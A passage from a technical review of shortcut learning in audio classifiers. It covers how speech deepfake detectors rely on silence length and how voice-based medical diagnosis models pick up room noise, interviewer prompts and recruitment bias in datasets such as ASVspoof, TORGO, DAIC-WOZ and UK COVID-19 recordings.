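Retraining recovers only two to five points, so unfamiliarity explains little of the drop in performance. The loss of the silences' content also explains little. When the silences are replaced with zeros, which removes their content but keeps their length and position, the detectors do almost as well as before, and LCNN does better. The error becomes large only when their length is also lost.

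The detectors retrained without silence still worked well on fakes from the six systems used in training, with an EER of 3.3% for SENet and 1.3% for AASIST. The speech therefore does contain traces of synthesis that a detector can learn, but the traces learned from six systems often failed to carry over to new ones. Silence length carries over more easily because developers of very different synthesisers have the same reason to cut silence. The original detectors' low error on unseen systems was supposed to show that they had learned about synthesis in general, but it depended heavily on silence length.

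Two features of the experiment make the case against length less clear. The software removed silence between words as well as at the ends, then joined the remaining pieces, which put unnatural breaks in the speech. Pauses are also part of how people talk, so a detector that picks up a synthesiser's misplaced pauses has found a real fault. When Zhang and colleagues used a coarser setting that left more silence in the files, SENet's EER fell from 20.1% to 8.7%, but this doesn't show whether the remaining pauses were useful evidence, were an accidental cue, or simply kept the speech intact.

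Elabid and Arar avoided this problem by trimming only the ends. They used WavLM Base, a pretrained speech encoder, kept it frozen and trained a small classifier on each of its twelve layers. For layer 4, with one of their two ways of averaging over time, the EERs on the 2019 test set were:

| | Original test files | Trimmed test files |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original files | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained on trimmed files | 5.4% | 6.0% |

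The classifier trained on the original files depended on the silence, and trimming the test files raised its error at every layer, by 6 to 20 points. After retraining, the increase was only 4.5 points, compared with 19 to 20 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Leaving the pauses intact may explain the difference, or WavLM may represent the traces in speech better than the older detectors do.

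Trimming silence also changes which encoder layers appear useful. With the original files, layer 1 had an EER of 3.2%, nearly as good as the middle layers, but its EER was 16.0% when both the training and test files were trimmed. Ranking layers on the untrimmed benchmark therefore partly measures how well they represent silence.

### Which fakes the cue exposes

Results for individual synthesis systems can differ greatly from the average over all thirteen. The clearest case is system A10, which combines the text-to-speech model Tacotron 2 with the waveform generator WaveRNN. The share of silence alone is enough to detect its fakes with an EER of 0.4%. Without silence, the three retrained detectors of Zhang and colleagues have EERs between 35% and 46% on the same fakes. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes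 a detector whose components each detect one kind of artefact. Its original components were weak on this same combination, but an added component that measured only the lengths of silences produced very strong evidence that the speech was fake.

An attacker can exploit this easily. Zhang and colleagues added silences from genuine recordings to both ends of the fakes, leaving the synthetic speech itself unchanged. SENet's EER rose from 1.1% to 23.1%, LCNN's from 6.8% to 25.4% and AASIST's from 1.6% to 15.9%. On the part of the 2021 edition that covers compressed speech from the internet, SENet's EER reached 72.7%, so it ranked the padded fakes as more genuine than the genuine speech.

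The type of silence mattered too. White noise raised SENet's EER on the 2019 test set only to 2.9%, and silence taken from other fakes, mostly converted speech, raised it to 2.7%. AASIST was less selective, with EERs of 12.6% and 10.1%. The added stretches differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap for SENet. SENet apparently depended on the content of silence as well as its presence, which makes it harder to fool with noise but no harder to fool with background copied from a real recording.

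Silence explains less outside the benchmark. The pattern is reversed in the In-the-Wild clips of public figures, where the median opening silence is zero seconds in genuine clips and 0.24 seconds in fakes. Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on silence measurements from the 2019 data, and its EER was 19% to 23% on the 2019 test set but 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild. For the WavLM classifiers trained on untrimmed speech, however, trimming the In-the-Wild clips changed the EER by at most 1.1 points. Trimming both training and test files lowered the EER of the layer 4 classifier above from 18.3% to 15.1%, a difference within the margin of error, though the improvement was clear in 11 of the 24 combinations of layer and averaging method. It is well established that these models depend on silence, but most of their error on new clips has other causes. In the earlier comparison of the two collections,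 the gap likewise remained large even though all the data had been trimmed.

### From perfect to worse than guessing

In the experiments so far, the link between silence and the label was already in the data. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the 2019 recordings by applying a change to every training file of one class and to none of the other. In the test, they applied the change either to the same class or to the opposite one. The table gives EERs for a Gaussian mixture model, an older kind of classifier that scores each short frame separately and averages the results. The first figure in each cell is for changing the genuine training files, and the second is for changing the fake ones. Without any planted cue, the model's EER was 7.9%.

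| Change | Same class in the test | Opposite class in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 97.9% |
| White noise | 0.0%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| Silence replaced by zeros | 2.4%, 0.6% | 81.7%, 90.5% |
| μ-law encoding | 0.4%, 0.4% | 78.8%, 82.0% |
| Adjusted loudness | 7.6%, 7.8% | 8.4%, 9.0% |

The synthetic speech contains the same traces in both columns, so a detector that relied only on those traces would score about the same in each. But the planted cue overrode them almost completely for every change except loudness. This classifier cannot directly measure duration, so in the silence test it had to learn that frames of pure zeros belong to one class, which is close to the rule the 2015 entry applied by hand.

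A planted cue that separates the classes perfectly is stronger than most accidental ones, so the experiment shows how badly a detector can fail rather than how badly existing detectors do fail. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural detectors, LCNN and a smaller version of AASIST, but their published EERs are identical in every row. This looks like a copying error, so the older classifier's figures are safer to use.

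### A graph of how fake speech comes about

Whether the content of a silence counts as a real trace of synthesis or an accident of one dataset depends on what a "real trace" is. Rubio and colleagues try to make the distinction precise with a causal graph. It starts with the mechanism $M$ that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. $M$ determines the true label $S$, and three kinds of property shape the waveform:

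- $Z$, the intrinsic traces of synthesis, such as errors in phase left by the waveform generator
- $C_d$, the accidental choices in a particular pipeline, such as how much silence remains at the ends or how loud the file is
- $C_i$, channel effects such as a telephone codec, which have nothing to do with $M$

The detector converts the waveform into an internal representation $\hat{Z}$ and bases its answer on that. In symbols, the two conditions for a shortcut from the first section are

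$$C_d \not\perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Z} \not\perp\!\!\!\perp C_d \mid Z$$

The crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of", and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the training data. The mechanism $M$ is the common cause, such as the place of recruitment in the clinic example. A codec applied equally to genuine and fake files fails the first condition, so any damage it does is domain shift.

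The graph alone does not show which properties belong in $Z$. $Z$ and $C_d$ have the same position in it, since arrows lead from $M$ to both and from both to the waveform. They differ in whether a property would survive a change of pipeline, which someone has to judge or test. Rubio and colleagues treat silent stretches as almost free of intrinsic traces, but Zhang and colleagues' result for the conversion system A18 suggests that some silences do contain them.

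### Padding, filtering and noise

Rubio and colleagues tested five versions of a detector built on XLS-R, a multilingual pretrained encoder. Three used standard augmentation, which randomly distorts the training recordings, in this case mostly with noise. The other two used a broader set of augmentations that also included room echo, codecs and silence trimming. The encoder was frozen in one of the three standard detectors and fine-tuned in the other four detectors. One fine-tuned detector with each kind of augmentation also trained on data from ASVspoof 5, the latest edition.

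The interventions fell into three groups. The first added four seconds of digital zeros or white noise to the beginning or end of a file. The second removed a band of frequencies (0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz) or everything above 4 kHz, and the third added background noise or changed the peak volume. Rubio and colleagues applied each change either to the fakes alone or to both classes. They measured the effect by the detection cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the decision threshold fixed on the unaltered files:

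$$\delta = \frac{\text{cost after the change} - \text{cost before}}{\text{cost before}}$$

Padding the start of the fakes with zeros gave $\delta = 63.73$ for the fine-tuned detector with standard augmentation and 0.49 for its counterpart with trimming. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first relies on silence and that trimming frees a detector from it. But $\delta$ is a ratio, and the first detector's original cost was only 0.004. Multiplying the published costs by $1 + \delta$ gives a different picture:

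| Detector | Cost before | $\delta$ | Cost after | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Standard, frozen encoder | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With trimming | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Standard, plus ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| With trimming, plus ASVspoof 5 data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

The first two detectors end at about the same detection cost, though their ratios differ by a factor of more than forty. The standard detector still has the largest rise, so there is still evidence that it depends on silence. The evidence that trimming removes this dependence is weaker, because the third and fourth detectors have nearly the same rise, yet Rubio and colleagues count the third as free of the shortcut and the fourth as still dependent on it. Trimming also worsens performance on unaltered files,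 where the third detector's detection cost is about fifty times that of the first. Absolute rises are also an imperfect measure, because a detector that already accepts many fakes has fewer left to get wrong.

The same arithmetic affects a comparison between editions. When Rubio and colleagues put white noise before the fakes, $\delta$ for the standard detector was 65.95 on the 2019 data and 0.67 on the 2021 data. They attribute the drop to less silence at the start of the genuine files in the 2021 edition. But the cost itself rose by about 0.26 on the 2019 data and 0.20 on the 2021 data, so most of the drop in $\delta$ comes from the higher starting cost in 2021, which was 0.302.

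Padding at the start may have pushed the speech out of the detector's input. Padding at the end still gave a $\delta$ of 43.73 for the standard detector, and it would not have pushed the speech out if the software keeps the beginning of each file. Rubio and colleagues also compared internal representations before and after padding. In the standard detectors, padding brought the representations of genuine and fake recordings closer together, as expected under the second condition for a shortcut. However, padding this long might disturb the representation of any detector.

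Filtering gave less specific results. All five detectors performed worse when the band below 2 kHz was removed from both classes, with $\delta$ between 3.78 and 71.43. Rubio and colleagues interpret this as lost evidence, since that band contains much of the speech and the damage did not depend on how a detector had been trained. Removing 5–8 kHz made little difference to most detectors. Telephone codecs also harmed the detectors by similar amounts, as one would expect from domain shift. With the GSM codec, $\delta$ was 0.81 for the standard detector and 0.68 for the one with trimming.

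### More data with the same bias

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a dataset with new speakers and attacks. Its genuine speech comes from a corpus with more than 4,000 speakers, recorded outside studios, and its training set has 18,797 genuine and 163,560 fake recordings. According to Rubio and colleagues, the organisers trimmed the non-speech intervals and equalised the energy in the evaluation data, but not in the training data. A detector that learns to rely on silence in training will therefore do worse in the evaluation, which is a better design than a test that rewards relying on silence.

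Rubio and colleagues compared genuine and fake files on eleven acoustic properties and found that adding the training data to the 2019 data did not reduce the bias. Silence and some measures of energy separated the two classes more strongly in the combined training set than in the 2019 data alone.

Detectors did not always depend more on a cue that was stronger in their training data. In the padding test, the standard detector's cost rose by 0.25 when it had trained on 2019 data alone and by 0.09 when it had also trained on ASVspoof 5 data. Dependence on energy did seem to grow. With loud background noise on both classes, the standard detector's cost rose to about 0.02 after training on 2019 data alone and to about 0.30 after training on both sets. The detectors with trimming reached about 0.43 and 1.65, respectively. This difference is just as clear in absolute costs, so it doesn't come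 from the ratio. It could still reflect a general weakness to noise, because noise hides traces of synthesis as well as changing the energy.

Silence still affects detectors trained on the newer data. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential parts of the input, on a detector tested with ASVspoof 5. For one text-to-speech system, about 25% of the highlighted evidence for "genuine" lay outside speech, compared with 7% for another system that was about equally hard to detect. Grad-CAM locates the influential input but does not show whether the cue is an odd pause or an unnatural background noise. Some dataset builders now look for such cues in advance. For *STOPA* (2025), a dataset for tracing fakes to the system that made them, the builders measured silence, peak volume, length and energy, trimmed the ends of the recordings, and then used a speech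 recogniser to check that the words were still intelligible.

### Genuine speech from a single source

The voice itself can also become a cue. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) points out that a text-to-speech system often gives its output a characteristic voice. A detector can learn to label that voice as fake, which won't help it detect speech from a system with a different voice.

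The genuine recordings pose a related problem, because in the 2019 edition they all come from VCTK. Participants in the 2021 edition could train only on the 2019 speech, but one of its tests added recordings from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020. Liu and colleagues broke down the results by source and found that the best entry, which had an EER of 15.6% overall, had an EER of 0.6% when the genuine test files came only from VCTK and 23.4% when they came from the 2018 challenge. The fakes came from all three sources even in the VCTK comparison. Fakes scored similarly across sources, but genuine speech from the unfamiliar sources scored closer to the fakes than VCTK speech did. The detectors had evidently learned to recognise genuine speech like that in VCTK, and they tended to reject genuine speech recorded elsewhere.

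Silence may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues used the share of silence in a file to separate genuine recordings from different sources. The EER was 11.9% between the familiar source and the 2018 challenge and 14.0% between the familiar source and the 2020 challenge, but 43.1% between the two challenges. So the two groups of genuine speech that the detectors rejected had similar shares of silence, and both differed from the training speech. Liu and colleagues say it would not be surprising if the detectors had learned the silence pattern of the training corpus. But the speakers and recording conditions also changed with the corpus, so the breakdown shows that the source matters but not how much of its effect comes from silence.

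## Room noise and recruitment as cues in diagnosis from voice and cough

Medical speech datasets can have a flaw like that of the 2019 ASVspoof data, because patients and healthy volunteers often come from different sources. Their recordings may differ in room, microphone or interviewer. Recruitment may also produce groups that differ in age or symptoms. Testing a model on silence can reveal a difference in rooms but not in age.

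### The interviewer's voice

Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy from the silences in the Pitt corpus. To test whether a model trained on speech picks up the recording noise, they fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the participants' speech alone and ran it on the interviewers' speech, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's diagnosis. Accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 98.1% on participants' speech.

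The diagnosis belonged to the participant, so the model must have used something other than the speaker's symptoms. It may have used the sound of the room and microphone, which both voices share, or the way interviewers talk to people with dementia. The same procedure gave 64.1% on the Mandarin dataset, where always answering "healthy" would give about 59%, so interviewing style seems to reveal little, at least in that dataset. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the interviewers' speech came only from sessions held out of training. If some did not, the model could have memorised how individual sessions sounded, which would also mean using recording noise, but in a less general way.

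They then reduced the noise and normalised the volume in both datasets, and trained again. The table gives accuracy before and after this processing.

| Part of the recording | Pitt, before | Pitt, after | Mandarin, before | Mandarin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

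The processing hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably destroys little evidence of dementia. Most of the 15 points that the Pitt model lost on whole recordings had therefore probably come from the noise.

The 63.1% may be no better than guessing, so it may not show that any of the cue survived. Liu and colleagues kept one recording per participant, and 168 of the 267 participants had Alzheimer's disease. The silence experiment used 260 recordings, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about 63%. The Mandarin silence result is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from only 65 recordings.

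Two research challenges, ADReSS in 2020 and ADReSSo in 2021, had distributed Pitt recordings with the noise reduced and the volume normalised. Whole recordings from these sets gave 80.7% and 77.7%, close to the 82.0% above. The silences alone gave 56.7% and 61.3%. The two groups are nearly equal in size in both sets, so the 61.3%, from 235 ADReSSo recordings, is hard to attribute to chance. Some noise may have survived the processing. Some speech may also have remained in the silences, because Liu and colleagues used software to find them in these sets, whereas the original Pitt corpus has timed transcripts.

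### Background noise and dysarthria

*On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) examines two collections of speech from people with and without dysarthria. Both were made to develop speech recognition, where varied recording conditions are harmless or even useful, but many researchers have since used them to test dysarthria detectors. Schu and colleagues estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background. It averaged 3.7 decibels for control speakers and −7.6 for speakers with dysarthria in UA-Speech, and 2.1 and −4.0 in TORGO.

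These gaps alone don't prove that the rooms differed, because dysarthria can weaken the voice, and a weaker voice lowers the ratio in any room. Schu and colleagues therefore trained seven kinds of detector on the speech, the stretches without speech, and the whole recordings. They tested each detector on one speaker at a time after training it on all the other speakers. The table covers four of the seven and gives the percentage of speakers each classified correctly.

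| Detector | UA-Speech: speech | Non-speech | Whole | TORGO: speech | Non-speech | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical classifier on a summary of the spectrum | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 | 57.8 |
| Autoencoder on spectrograms | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.8 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |

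UA-Speech has 28 speakers. The paper describes 14 for TORGO, but its percentages only make sense for 15. Always giving the more common answer would score about 54% on UA-Speech and 53% on TORGO. The autoencoder classified every speaker in both collections correctly from the non-speech stretches, in each of three training runs. Luck can't explain that, even with so few people. Schu and colleagues found the non-speech stretches by aligning the recordings with their transcripts. Alignment is harder when speech is unclear, so some disordered speech may have remained, but it is hard to see how leftover speech could support better classification than the speech itself.

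On TORGO, the classical classifier reached 88.9% on the non-speech stretches but only 57.8% on whole recordings, so it made little use of the noise cue there even though it was available. On UA-Speech, the same classifier rose from 81.0% on speech to 100% on whole recordings, as one would expect if it used the noise.

Schu and colleagues suggest that frozen wav2vec 2.0 did badly on the non-speech stretches because its training on noisy speech makes it less sensitive to noise. But this detector did no better on speech, so it may have learned nothing. Jouaiti and Ma used wav2vec 2.0 vectors with a different classifier and got a weighted F1 of 0.90 from the non-speech parts of TORGO, which also counts against the idea that the encoder filters out noise.

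Reducing the noise in the recordings may not remove the cue. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection*, a 2025 paper that uses a noise-reduced version of UA-Speech, warns that the two groups' recordings still differ in ways unrelated to the disorder. Noise reduction leaves distortions that depend on the original noise, and a model may be able to use them to tell the groups apart.

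### Five corpora and a missing baseline

To find out how common the problem is, Jouaiti and Ma tested five clinical corpora. They trained a classifier on whole recordings, on only the first second, or on the parts without speech, using three sets of features, and repeated everything after noise reduction. Training on the parts without speech often worked as well as training on whole recordings, and they conclude that cues outside speech may substantially influence results on several widely used datasets.

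Jouaiti and Ma's UCLASS test predicted the recording site rather than a diagnosis. For the other four corpora, the table gives the range of weighted F1 across the three feature sets. Weighted F1 is the average of each class's F1, weighted by the size of the class. Jouaiti and Ma give no chance level, so the last column adds one. The number of people in each test set follows from their 80/20 split.

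| Corpus | People in the test | Whole recording | Silence | Silence, noise reduced | Without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, extended (depression) | about 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.66 |
| TORGO (dysarthria) | 3 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 | about 0.5 |
| NeuroVoz (Parkinson's) | about 22 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 | about 0.5 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's) | about 7 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 | about 0.5 |

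The depression corpus has 275 people, of whom 209 are not depressed. Always answering "not depressed" is right for 76% of them. The F1 for that class is then 0.86 and the F1 for "depressed" is 0, which gives

$$0.76 \times \frac{2 \times 0.76}{1 + 0.76} + 0.24 \times 0 = 0.66$$

Two of the three silence scores are within 0.01 of this score. The third, 0.74, exceeds it by less than the margin of error for 55 people. The classifier did hardly better on whole recordings, so silence matched a result that was close to guessing. The scores for the first second and for the whole recording are also identical to two decimals for all three feature sets, which would be unlikely if the classifiers had learned from such different inputs. This part of the study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether room noise indicates depression.

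On TORGO, by contrast, the scores are high, but the test set has only three speakers. A classifier that guessed once for each speaker would get all three right one time in eight. The earlier experiments by Schu and colleagues are much better evidence, since they tested every speaker in turn. Jouaiti and Ma did usefully show that the score on silence was still 0.92 after they equalised the loudness of the TORGO files, so the silences differ in more than volume.

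The two Parkinson's corpora give different results. In MDVR-KCL, a set of smartphone recordings of 37 people, scores were lower on silence than on whole recordings with every feature set, contrary to the general conclusion. After noise reduction, one feature set scored 0.87 on silence and the other two 0.60 and 0.54, about the variation one would expect with seven people in the test. The NeuroVoz results support the conclusion more. Scores on silence were nearly as high as on whole recordings, and the scores fell after noise reduction, even though the corpus's makers report recording everyone with the same equipment in the same environment. But with about 22 people in the test, a score of 0.71 is still at the edge of what guessing could produce.

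Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording and tested them on whole recordings. The classifiers scored from 0.65 to 0.78 on these four corpora. They take this as evidence that the useful features do not represent speech. That argument doesn't work for NeuroVoz, which had the highest score, because 90% of its recordings contain speech in the first second.

Excluding UCLASS, silence did as well as or better than whole recordings in five of the twelve comparisons made before noise reduction, three on TORGO and two on the depression corpus. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them. Their study confirms a known problem in TORGO and gives a reason to examine NeuroVoz more closely, but it does not show that the problem is common.

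### Questions that give away the answer

The depression corpus has a better-documented cue in the interviewer's words. In the original DAIC-WOZ interviews, an animated character called Ellie asks questions that a hidden person chooses from a list of 191 prompts. In the paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers on transcripts of either the participant's answers or Ellie's prompts.

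A graph-based classifier had an average F1 of 0.88 from Ellie's prompts and 0.85 from the answers. Longformer, a language model, scored 0.84 from the prompts and 0.72 from the answers. Burdisso and colleagues reached 0.90 by combining two graph-based classifiers and labelling a person as depressed only if both agreed. The evaluation set had 35 interviews, and the published scores correspond to four errors for the prompts, five for the answers and three for the combination. The graph-based results show that a model can classify nearly everyone in this set from Ellie's prompts alone, but a difference of one error doesn't show that the prompts are more informative than the answers.

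The cue is mostly in the second half of the interview, when Ellie asks about past mental-health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 on Ellie's prompts from the second half alone and 0.60 on those from the first. Ellie may ask anyone whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression, but someone who says yes gets follow-up questions, such as whether they still go to therapy. The graph-based classifier relied on these follow-up questions, which only reflect what the participant has just disclosed. A person with undiagnosed depression would answer no and not be asked them, yet these are the people it is most important for a screening tool to find.

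Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ's official test set of 47 interviews. The graph-based classifier still did slightly better with the interviewer's words than with the participant's, but it scored only 0.62 and 0.59. Longformer scored 0.53 with the interviewer's words and 0.68 with the participant's. The researchers had chosen the best of several configurations on the same 35 interviews that gave the earlier scores, which probably explains part of the drop. The prompts are therefore a weaker cue than the 2024 results suggested, and they don't help every model.

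The result for ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus with 116 participants, is far stronger. Longformer had an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's, averaged over five splits of the data. Watawana and colleagues attribute this to recurring questions about family, work and the past week. But ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so they ran a speech recogniser on all the audio between the participant's turns. Recognisers sometimes turn silence or noise into stock phrases, and one of the interviewer turns they print from another corpus reads "Thanks for watching!". Some of the 0.98 may therefore come from differences in background noise that reached the classifier as text, a possibility they do not test.

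### Recruiting people because they have symptoms

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers tried to detect infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of them with a score above 0.90. Their own study had recordings from 67,842 people in England with a laboratory test result, 23,514 of whom were infected. Everyone used the same website, on their own phone or computer, to record a sentence, three sharp exhalations, one cough and a series of three coughs. So, unlike in the Pitt or UA-Speech recordings, no clinic room separated the groups, although homes and devices varied.

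Participants came from REACT, a national survey that tested randomly chosen people whether or not they felt ill, and from the government's Test and Trace service, where most people got tested because they had symptoms. Infected people without symptoms would rarely have used Test and Trace, so few could join the study. Most people in a random survey are uninfected and feel well. In the pooled data, therefore, nearly all infected participants had symptoms and most uninfected participants had none.

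The table shows how much this matters. The general-population row is an illustrative example from Coppock and colleagues in which 2% of people are infected. The last column gives the AUC when the only predictor is whether the person has any symptoms.

| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined the study | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
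| General population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

COVID-19 causes coughing, so the link between cough and infection is partly real, but recruitment made it spuriously stronger. In the clinic example in the first section, the place of recruitment was a common cause of the label and the hum. In Coppock and colleagues' causal graph, enrolment is instead a common effect, since both infection and symptoms influence who joins. Analysing only the people who joined changes how infection and symptoms are related, even if nothing else influences both.

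Their best classifier, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled audio, had an AUC of 0.846 on the recorded sentence when they divided participants at random, almost exactly the same as the AUC of the yes-or-no question. When they tested it on 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on recruitment source, age band, gender and six measures of symptoms and respiratory illness, the AUC fell to 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644). For the series of three coughs, it fell from 0.809 to 0.577.

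The AUC on the matched test set was still only 0.635 when the training set was matched as well, so training on unmatched people does not alone explain the low score. Coppock and colleagues also ran two common tests of generalisation. The AUC was 0.800 on a test set that included places, ethnic groups and first languages held out of training, and 0.818 on people who joined later. Neither test exposed the problem, because both groups had come through the same two recruitment routes.

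*Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recruitment source alone predicts infection with an AUC of 0.997 in one of the study's training sets. An audio classifier isn't given the recruitment source, but it can use any audible difference between the two groups of volunteers. He, Wang and colleagues caution that the figure is a reason to use matched tests, not evidence that audio classifiers exploit the recruitment source.

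### The symptom questionnaire

Matching removes real diagnostic information in a cough along with the spurious cues that inflate the score. In the matched test set, 93% of people had symptoms, so the classifier mostly had to distinguish COVID-19 from other causes of the same symptoms. The AUC of 0.619 therefore understates how well it could detect COVID-19 in the general population.

To estimate that, Coppock and colleagues selected recordings so that age, gender and symptoms were distributed as in the general population during the pandemic. On this set, a classifier using only audio had an AUC of 0.733, one using only reported symptoms and basic personal details had 0.757, and one using both kinds of data had 0.787. Audio alone did not outperform a questionnaire, but adding it to one gave a small, statistically clear improvement, though the paper's title does not suggest this.

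Whether 0.03 of AUC is useful depends on the costs of errors. Coppock and colleagues measured the benefit of a test in infections prevented. Let $\pi$ be the share of people infected, $R$ the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and $\varepsilon$ the cost of isolating anyone, in the same unit. If a missed case causes no additional infections, the expected benefit per test is

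$$\pi (R - \varepsilon) \times \text{sensitivity} - (1 - \pi)\, \varepsilon \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Sensitivity is the share of infected people the test detects, and specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears. The question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80 in the general population above. With $\pi = 0.02$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the benefit is about 9 prevented infections per 1,000 people. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 turns this into a net loss equal to 29 infections, because so many healthy people have to isolate. Coppock and colleagues compared the questionnaire with and without audio over a range of such values, and neither was always better.

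They repeated the comparison on recordings from an independent project at the University of Cambridge. On the project's original test set, predictions from symptoms had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for their audio classifier and 0.66 for the project's. This replicates the finding that a questionnaire does better than audio, though not the drop after matching.

In *Sounds of COVID-19* (2021), Han, Xia and colleagues at Cambridge tried to remove several sources of bias. They used only English speakers, balanced age and gender, and put no one's recordings in both the training and test sets. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.71 on 200 people, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.77. They did not balance symptoms, which 84% of infected participants reported, compared with 49% of the others. With these proportions, asking only whether someone had symptoms would give an AUC of about 0.67, which is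 inside the interval for audio. The classifier still had an AUC of 0.66 among recordings from people with symptoms, so it must have used more than whether someone had symptoms, though it could have used which symptoms they had.

Han and colleagues also deliberately biased the training data. When 85% of the uninfected people in it were women, the classifier detected only 23% of the infected women in the test, while clearing 93% of the uninfected ones. When most of the Italian speakers in the training data were infected, it labelled nearly every Italian speaker in the test as infected. The language bias affected voice recordings strongly and coughs only slightly, as expected if the classifier was responding to language. These experiments are direct evidence that recruitment can create shortcuts, because the researchers controlled who was in the data.

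### After matching

An AUC of 0.619 on matched people is better than guessing. It could come from a real effect of the virus on the voice, or from something nobody measured, such as an unreported symptom or the background sound where people recorded themselves. In one test, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. This left no infected voices, so a sound unique to infection could not explain any remaining ability to predict the label. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55. This suggests that unmeasured confounders account for some of the performance that remains after matching, but they call their attempts inconclusive.

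Newer models have not improved on the 2023 result. He et al. tested three pretrained audio encoders, two of them designed for health sounds, on recordings from the same 1,814 matched people and got AUCs between 0.538 and 0.577. They kept the encoders frozen, so fine-tuning might have given higher AUCs.

Their main experiment examined a popular way to train such models, in which the model learns to match each recording with that participant's own questionnaire. A model could succeed at this by detecting the disease or by recognising, say, the participant's sex. They compared correct pairing with pairing each recording with the questionnaire of another person who had the same diagnosis. With one encoder, correct pairing raised the AUC for predicting sex from the resulting vectors by 19 points, but the difference disappeared when the other person also had the same sex. Correct pairing did not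 clearly change disease detection in any of 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, including datasets on tuberculosis. It could still have small benefits, but a model that is better at matching recordings with questionnaires is not necessarily better at detecting illness.

### Controlling both the recording and the recruitment

The UK study comes closest to dealing with both problems, since everyone recorded themselves in the same way and the researchers matched people on many characteristics. Recent studies of other diseases usually deal with only one. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, re-examined a Swedish dataset for detecting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from a long "ah". The dataset has 1,246 recordings that 68 people made on their own smartphones. Age is a likely confounder because COPD is more common in older people.

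The dataset's creators described patients and controls as matched on age to within five years. Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted people instead of recordings and found that eight of the 37 controls had no patient within five years of their age. The average ages of patients and controls differed by 0.73 standard deviations. Some participants had supplied many more recordings than others, so averaging over recordings reversed the direction of the age difference.

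Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew sets of about two dozen age-matched pairs, in which age and gender no longer predicted the disease (AUCs of 0.510 and 0.479). The best classifier that used the voice without age had an AUC of 0.717 (interval 0.552 to 0.859). Classifiers that had also received age in training did worse on the matched people, with AUCs from 0.531 to 0.679, apparently because they had relied on age and learned less about the voice. So something in the recordings other than age seems to predict COPD, though the interval only just excludes very weak performance. Kafentzis and Arvaniti could not rule out recording conditions. The released data consist of measurements such as pitch and loudness variation, so nobody can extract the silences and test them.

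A different solution is to avoid comparing patients with healthy volunteers. *Comparator Loss* (2025) describes recordings from a service where people who expect to lose their voice record themselves at home to create a synthetic replacement. The healthy volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions, and the paper warns that a model may partly learn this difference. It argues that comparing groups of patients from the service is much safer, because the patients all recorded in similar conditions. They also joined through the same service, although their ages and illnesses may still differ.

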